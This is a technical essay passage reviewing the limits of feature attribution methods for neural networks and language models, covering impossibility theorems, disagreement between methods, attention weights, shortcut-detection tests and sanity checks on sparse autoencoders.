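### What the proof needs

With several inputs, completeness alone doesn't prove this, because a method could encode information about the slopes in how it divides the total among them. Linearity prevents that by requiring that, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score its own function would get alone. We can then repeat the argument with f and h for any one input of a larger model.

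The class of models the user is choosing from must also be rich enough. For each kind of behaviour near the input, it must contain a model that behaves that way and whose output at the baseline keeps the score the same. For versions of SHAP that average over many baselines, the average output over those baselines must be adjustable in the same way. A single ReLU was enough in our example, and according to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, neural networks easily meet the requirement.

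Finally, the argument applies only to local questions. If the user asks whether the output is higher at 1 than at 0, the score of 1 gives the right answer for both models. Enough of the baseline must lie outside the region the user is asking about that the model can change there without changing the right answer.

The theorem is about what a user can infer from the scores of a method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Other papers sometimes describe it as a conflict between axioms. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) states that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, and Sarpong and Commey describe a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. Both descriptions are wrong, because integrated gradients satisfy both axioms.

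### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers the worst case, and attribution may be much more reliable for a trained network. If we know that the model is linear, dividing each score by the input's distance from the baseline gives the exact slope. For a quadratic, ax² + bx, the score at x = 1 is a + b and the slope is 2a + b. If a and b are independent draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the score and the slope have opposite signs only about 10% of the time. That is far better than a coin toss, although someone could still choose a quadratic for which the score has the wrong sign.

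The result also depends on what the user wants to know. In the first section's example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, integrated gradients correctly give x a score of 1 although the slope is 0. It is therefore fair to reply that the theorem only proves that contribution and local effect differ, but people do use contributions to answer local questions. Bilodeau and colleagues apply their result to recourse, where a rejected loan applicant asks what to change, and to finding spurious features. An applicant whose income has a large positive score could reasonably conclude that earning slightly more would help, but with a model like h it would hurt.

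The theorem doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete, and the gradient correctly gives 1 for f and −1 for h. A user can also settle the question without any attribution method by querying the model at x = 1.01, where f outputs 1.01 and h outputs 0.99. For a question about a whole neighbourhood, the user can try random points. If a tenth of the small changes to an application would reverse the decision, 44 random tries have a 99% chance of finding at least one.

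Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once a user has defined the task, simply evaluating the model many times can outperform many complex attribution methods. This approach requires a definite question, which someone using a heatmap to look for an unknown fault doesn't yet have.

### Does the gradient escape?

The gradient describes the model at one exact point. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask whether it also gives us any information about the model elsewhere. They start with the set of functions that the model could be, given what we already know about it and its output for the input being explained. They call an explanation informative if ruling out the functions that contradict it leaves a less complex set. They measure complexity by how well the functions in a set can fit random labels of 1 and −1 (the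 Rademacher complexity).

For a linear model, the gradient and output at one point identify the function completely, so the gradient is very informative. If the function can also have tiny, steep wiggles around the straight line, the gradient at a point describes only a wiggle. The functions that match that gradient and output can then fit random labels as well as the full set of functions could. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative if we know only that the function is differentiable, and that SHAP is uninformative if we know only that the model is a decision tree. Gradients become informative when the function's slope and curvature are limited, and SHAP becomes informative when the tree is shallow.

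Their definition addresses a gap in faithfulness, since an explanation that just repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful but gives the user no new information. However, the standard is extremely demanding when the set of possible functions is so large. Even the exact outputs at a thousand inputs would be uninformative about an arbitrary differentiable function, because it could still behave in any way between those inputs. The result is therefore less a defect of gradients than a reason to check how smooth a model is before generalising from any single explanation. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers disclose such properties, or certify that an explanation holds throughout a region. They also doubt that current methods could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. They analyse tabular data and leave the consequences for images to later work.

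### Simple models can cause trouble too

Suppose a model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1, and so outputs 1. Setting either input or both to 0 lowers the output by 1. For the sum of the removed inputs' scores to predict this drop every time, each input would need a score of 1 and the two scores would need to add up to 1, which is impossible. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that such additive attributions fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and contrasts these with the functions with many linear pieces that Bilodeau and colleagues assume. It also proves a positive result for methods that score groups of features. In the example above, a joint score of 1 for the pair, counted only when both inputs are present, predicts the effect of every removal correctly.

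Correlated features cause another problem when a model is retrained. Suppose c is a copy of a. One training run might produce the model 3a + b, and another might produce 3c + b, which makes the same predictions. A faithful ranking puts a above c for the first model and c above a for the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* proves that under such collinearity no ranking can be faithful, stable across training runs, and complete. Complete here means that every pair of features is ranked, and has nothing to do with the sum of the scores. A method can therefore avoid the problem by leaving a and c unranked relative to each other. Someone who wants to explain one particular network, though, doesn't need its ranking to match another network's.

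### Many methods, one recipe

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, give a different argument that no method can be best for everything. They show that eight popular methods all approximate the model with a linear one, g, chosen to minimise

E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

Here x₀ is the input, ξ is a random change to it, and ℓ measures how badly g matches the model f after that change. The methods differ in ξ and ℓ. LIME, KernelSHAP (the usual way to estimate SHAP values) and occlusion all switch features on and off and compare the outputs of f and g. The gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input and integrated gradients compare their slopes. The slope of g is constant, and it fits best when it equals the average slope of f over the changes. The eighth method, C-LIME, is a version of LIME that adds continuous noise.

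We can apply four of these recipes to the model h at x = 1:

| Method | Where it averages the slope | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | At x = 1 only | −1 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.5 | Mostly between 0 and 2 | −0.37 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 1 | Mostly between −1 and 3 | 0.23 |
| Integrated gradients | From 0 to 1 | 1 |

All four numbers are correct averages. SmoothGrad changes sign when the user doubles the standard deviation of the noise, because more of the noisy copies land on the rising part of h.

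Han and colleagues proved a "no free lunch" theorem that if an explanation fits the model well in one neighbourhood, there is always another where its worst error is at least the distance between the model and the closest linear model. For example, the straight line closest to h between 0 and 1 is x + 0.5, which is off by 0.5 at both ends and in the middle, and any other line is off by more than that somewhere. This is hardly surprising, since a straight line can't follow a bend, and the neighbourhood where the explanation fails may be one that nobody cares about. But the theorem does imply that nobody can identify the best explanation without first specifying the neighbourhood. It doesn't cover Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or DeepLIFT, which don't fit its framework.

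In tests on data about life expectancy and home loans, Han and colleagues found that the best attribution method depended on how they altered the features. They altered the features that each method ranked as least important and measured how much the prediction changed. Methods that scale the input or switch features off did best when they set those features to zero. The gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added continuous noise.

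One proposed rule for choosing between methods is that the explanation of a linear model should recover its weights. For continuous data, this favours the gradient and SmoothGrad over integrated gradients. But integrated gradients are also exact for a linear model, since they give what each input contributed to the output. The rule works for a user who wants the model's weights, but it gives other users no reason to prefer weights to contributions.

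### How often do methods disagree?

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 said the methods often disagreed. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Almost none compared the scores themselves, because the methods use different scales.

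The researchers then compared six methods on tables, news articles and photographs. On a neural network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants. On a network that classifies news articles, most pairs of methods shared fewer than 10% of their top 11 words at the same position. On photographs, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001, while LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions instead of pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.90.

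Some of these measures need careful interpretation. Matching positions is a harsh standard. If one method puts a new word at the top and keeps the rest in order, every other word moves down one place and the score is zero. Counting shared top features is lenient on COMPAS, where the researchers compared the top five of seven features. Any two such lists share at least three features, so the score can't fall below 0.6.

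In a separate study, 25 people looked at pairs of conflicting explanations for COMPAS predictions and said which they would rely on. When they saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 67% of the time it was an option and gradient × input 7% of the time. A third of the reasons they gave were about the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it came out. Another third were that one explanation matched their intuition, so they were judging by plausibility. Fourteen participants had run into such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two used a measure such as fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary heuristics or didn't know what to do, comes from these 14 people.

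### Error, or different questions?

The linear-fit account predicts much of the disagreement. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but neither method in the first pair agreed with either method in the second. The first pair gives slopes and the second gives contributions, which can rank the inputs differently even in a linear model, as with the two investments in the first section. Krishna and colleagues suggest that methods may disagree more about complex models because each method gets the explanation wrong in a different way. This may be true, but we can't tell from the disagreement alone.

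Even methods that all measure contributions can define them differently. *GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreement to how a method replaces missing features and how it handles interactions. In one example, the feature x₄ enters the model only through the term 2x₄. A method that ignores correlations when replacing missing features gives x₄ a purely linear effect, while one that accounts for them adds a curved part, because x₄ also carries information about another feature, x₃. *GRANITE* looks for regions of the data where the explanations agree. For the model h, splitting the data at 0.5 would be enough, since h is linear on each side, provided that the baseline is on the same side as the input.

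Sarpong and Commey argue that which of two methods is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, criteria for faithfulness also conflict because they define different quantities. But these differences don't justify every conflict. When the z⁺ rule gives nearly the same map for "cat" and "dog" and the gradient does not, a user who wants to know why the network chose "cat" has good reason to reject the z⁺ map. To check a disagreement, one can give both methods the same output to explain, the same baseline and the same way of removing features. If they still disagree, at least one may be a poor approximation, and direct queries can help show which.

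Attribution methods can agree without being reliable. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a model so that different methods give more similar explanations, but takes no position on which explanations are right. If the training makes the model closer to linear, the explanations may also become more accurate. But two methods can agree because they share a flaw. For example, gradient × input and integrated gradients with a black baseline both give every black pixel a score of 0 when black is stored as 0.

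## Do the same doubts apply to language models?

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each one, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The gradient gives a score for each of these numbers, so the user has to combine a token's scores into one before drawing a map. Some people take the length of the gradient vector (its L2 norm), and others take its average. Gradient × input multiplies each score by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products.

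With two-number embeddings, two words might score like this:

| Word | Gradient | Embedding | Length | Average | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3, −3) | (0.5, 0.4) | 4.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Second | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 1 | 2 |

The first word ranks higher by length and lower by the other two measures, although the gradient is the same throughout.

Choosing a baseline is also harder for text than for photographs. A black image might represent missing input, but no embedding clearly represents a missing word. Users have tried a vector of zeros, the average embedding, and the special tokens that models use for padding, hidden words and unknown words.

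A reader also cannot easily spot a wrong map. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows four maps of one film review for BERT, an early transformer language model. The token "eastwood" scores highest by gradient length, lowest by gradient × input and LIME, and in the middle by integrated gradients. A developer who suspects that the model relies on actors' names could not tell from these maps whether it does.

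### Randomizing a text classifier

The randomization test gives different results for text than for photographs. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, researchers trained BERT to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, then randomized its layers from the output down. They again drew integrated gradients maps with and without multiplying by the input. The multiplied maps for photographs still showed the object after several layers were randomized, but both versions for text changed immediately, and their median cosine similarity to the original maps was close to zero.

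An embedding has no visible pattern that multiplying by the input could copy into the map. The method then adds up the products for each token, and the positive and negative ones largely cancel.

The researchers conclude that saliency maps are more sensitive to a model's weights for text than for images. But they compared the text maps by cosine similarity and the image maps mainly by SSIM. By rank correlation, the image maps changed just as quickly, so the difference is mostly in what a viewer sees.

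Their sample was also small, with averages taken over ten examples, and rank correlation is noisy for short sentences. Its standard deviation is 0.41 for two random orderings of seven tokens, compared with about 0.003 for the pixels of a 299 × 299 image, so a correlation of 0.4 on one short sentence could easily be chance.

### Planting a shortcut in the text

Bastings and colleagues planted shortcuts in film reviews and online comments to test whether the maps would reveal them. They invented new tokens and added texts in which these tokens determined the label. In the simplest version, a single token was enough. In another, the label depended on which of two tokens came first, and in a third, a token affected the label only if a second one was also present.

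They then checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test texts where only the shortcut predicted the label, every model trained with shortcuts was at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original texts were 50% accurate. A faithful ranking should therefore put the shortcut tokens first. This is a fairer test than requiring all the attribution to fall on the planted feature.

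The score is precision, the share of the shortcut's tokens that a method ranks at the top (the top one for a single token, the top two for a pair). These are the results for short film reviews, with BERT and with an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time:

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
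| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

The length of the gradient did best on BERT, with a precision of at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. Averaging the gradient instead of taking its length made the scores nearly useless. Bastings and colleagues say this explains why an earlier attempt to find single-token shortcuts with averaged scores succeeded only 12–13% of the time.

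No method was best for both models. Gradient × input found every one-token shortcut in the LSTM, but on long reviews its precision fell to 0.35 when the shortcut needed a second token. Bastings and colleagues suggest that the gradient works better on BERT because connections that skip over layers make it less noisy. They trained each model only once, so another run might change some of these figures.

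On BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline had the same precision as gradient × input, to two decimal places, in all nine combinations. Bastings and colleagues take this to mean that following the path from the baseline makes no difference. The result is odd because the gradient would normally change along that path in a network as nonlinear as BERT, as it seems to have done in the LSTM.

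### Are attention weights an explanation?

Many language models have attention layers, which average the tokens' vectors using weights that sum to 1. People often display these weights like a saliency map, as a heatmap of which tokens mattered to the prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice mainly on LSTMs that read the text in both directions. They compared attention with the gradient and with the effect of deleting each word, using Kendall's τ, another measure of how far two rankings agree. For film reviews, the average correlation between attention and the gradient was 0.37 in the LSTM and about 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately. They admit that noise from many irrelevant words could lower the correlation, but it should have affected the simpler model too.

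Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the model fixed. In one negative review, the model put most of its attention on "waste". They found other weights that put most of it on "was", and the output stayed at 0.01. Randomly shuffling the weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

This can happen because an LSTM mixes information from the whole sentence into the vector at each position. If three positions would each give an output of 1 on their own, any weights that sum to 1 also give an output of 1, whether most of the attention is on the first word or the last. Attention did matter when a few words were decisive. For hospital notes that the model classified as describing a patient with diabetes, shuffling the weights often changed the prediction a lot.

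Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that nobody had shown that a real model would produce the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, but a trained model uses the same parameters to compute the weights for every text. A typical film review has 179 tokens and the output is a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same result.

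Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention. When they gave every token equal weight, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of the two news datasets. They excluded both because attention can't explain much in a model that doesn't need it.

They then trained whole models to match the original predictions while using different attention weights. This was possible, but the weights could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's unless the predictions also changed more. To find out whether the new weights were as informative as the old ones, they gave both to a simple model that saw each word without its context. These are its F1 scores:

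| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the model trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights clearly contain information about which words are useful for the task. But like ROAR, this test measures how useful the words are to a new model, and the LSTM may not have relied on those words.

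Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that attention often disagrees with other measures of importance, and that their results should worry anyone who wants one true, faithful account of a prediction. They defend attention as a plausible explanation and a partial view of how the model works. The two papers therefore agree on more than their titles suggest. A high attention weight is poor evidence by itself that a word influenced the prediction, but it is a reason to test whether it did.

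Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied only tasks where attention correlated well with feature importance, and their experiments with people still led them to reject attention as an explanation. However, they measured trust and reliance, not faithfulness. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the debate as unlikely to end soon. If anything, transformers make the original problem worse, because each layer mixes information between tokens before the next layer computes its attention.

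### Explaining generated text

A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the answer so far. If it works through a calculation before giving the total, a saliency map for the total may highlight the intermediate steps and miss the numbers in the prompt.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this by tracing attribution back through the generated steps. On two question-answering datasets, with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, the traced maps outperformed direct ones in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The paper presents this as evidence that its method better captures the model's causal reasoning. But the comparisons are removal tests, which are no easier to interpret for text than for photographs.

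Testing a saliency map by deleting words requires choosing what to put in their place. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) replaces the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens with zeros and measures how far the probability of the correct next token falls. Models don't normally see zero vectors in training, so the unfamiliar input may cause part of the drop. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* addresses this problem in its definition of faithfulness, which requires the scores to predict the effects of a stated set of valid interventions to within a stated tolerance. Hiding words is valid only if the model saw text with hidden words during training.

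The model's memory can also make deletion tests misleading. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) deletes the sentences that a method ranks as important and checks whether the model can still produce the same content. The model can often write something plausible from what it learned in training. If a prompt gives a famous person's birthplace, for example, deleting that sentence may not change the answer. The model may still have used the sentence when it was there, just as a network can use one of two duplicate features.

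Some tests also keep different amounts of text for different methods. If a test keeps each token with a probability that depends on its score, a method that gives every token a high score keeps more of the prompt, which makes its task easier. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects for this by giving every method the same average probability of keeping a token. The evidence can still be thin. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) compares methods on six models but only seven prompts.

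### Testing attributions inside the model

Researchers can also attribute an output to the model's internal activations. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites these activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and label each one by reading the texts that activate it most. They can then switch a feature off or turn it up to check whether the output changes as the feature's attribution score predicts.

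Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attribution scores on GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters and is tiny by current standards. They trained two classifiers, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict a film review's sentiment from the features at one layer. They scored 116 features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input. To check the scores, they turned up each feature inside GPT-2 and measured how much this favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

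For the linear classifier, where all three methods give identical scores, the size of a feature's score had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the size of its effect. For the neural network, this correlation was 0.28 with SHAP and integrated gradients. None of the three methods reliably predicted whether a feature would push towards "wonderful" or "awful". The methods' scores for the neural network correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80, so their agreement was not evidence that they were right about GPT-2.

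Part of the failure on direction comes from how the researchers averaged the scores. For the linear classifier, a feature's overall score is

weight × (average activation in the test sentences − average activation in the background sentences)

Both sets of sentences came from the same dataset, so the two averages should be nearly equal and the sign of the difference is mostly chance. If the weight is 2 and the averages are 0.48 and, for the background sample, 0.50, the score is −0.04. With a background sample that averages 0.46, it would be +0.04. The classifier's weights, which don't have this problem, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effect.

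Scores for individual sentences also avoid the problem, but they did only a little better. Among the features active in a sentence, the average correlation between SHAP scores and the effect of removing the features was 0.20 for size and 0.14 for direction with the linear classifier. Both correlations were below 0.10 with the neural network.

The scores explain the classifiers, but the interventions test GPT-2. SHAP could describe a classifier perfectly and still predict GPT-2's behaviour badly if GPT-2 uses the features differently. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using such scores to explain GPT-2 than against SHAP itself.

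Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences. SHAP identified the changed features fairly well when they added an emotional clause to a neutral sentence, with an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. It did little better than chance, at 0.52, when they deleted the only emotional word. The hospital tag posed a similar problem on X-rays without it.

### Do readable features show that a model has learned something?

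All of this assumes that the features themselves reflect what the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, adapted the randomization test to check this. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights.

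They scored the features with a common automated procedure, in which another language model reads examples of text that activate a feature, writes a description of the feature, and uses it to judge whether the activating tokens are marked correctly in new examples. In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores were near chance only in a control where each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared.

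A random network can produce readable features because it still processes the same token consistently. If a feature responds only to the word "river", a description of it will be accurate whether or not the network has learned anything about rivers. Similarly, the edges in saliency maps of random image networks come from the input.

Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate trained networks from random ones. They computed the entropy of each feature's activation across different tokens, which is 0 bits for a feature that responds to one token and 3 bits for one that responds equally to eight. The entropy rose in later layers of trained models, as we would expect if the features became more abstract, but stayed lower in random models. The researchers therefore claim only that a high average readability score can't prove that sparse autoencoders find something in trained models,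 not that the autoencoders find nothing.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and restricted the autoencoder instead. They fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or let its directions move only a limited distance from a random start. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for readability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. For editing the language model's behaviour through the autoencoder's features, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72.

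The limit on movement was fairly loose. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to that start. Training could therefore have shaped some of these "random" features considerably. Another experiment by Korznikov and colleagues avoids this objection. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of these features, even though they accounted for 71% of the variation in the data.

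The editing result matters most for anyone who hopes to settle these doubts by intervening on the model. If changing a feature changes the output, the feature's direction affects the model's behaviour. But many other directions may affect it too, and this doesn't show that the model uses this one as a unit in its computation.
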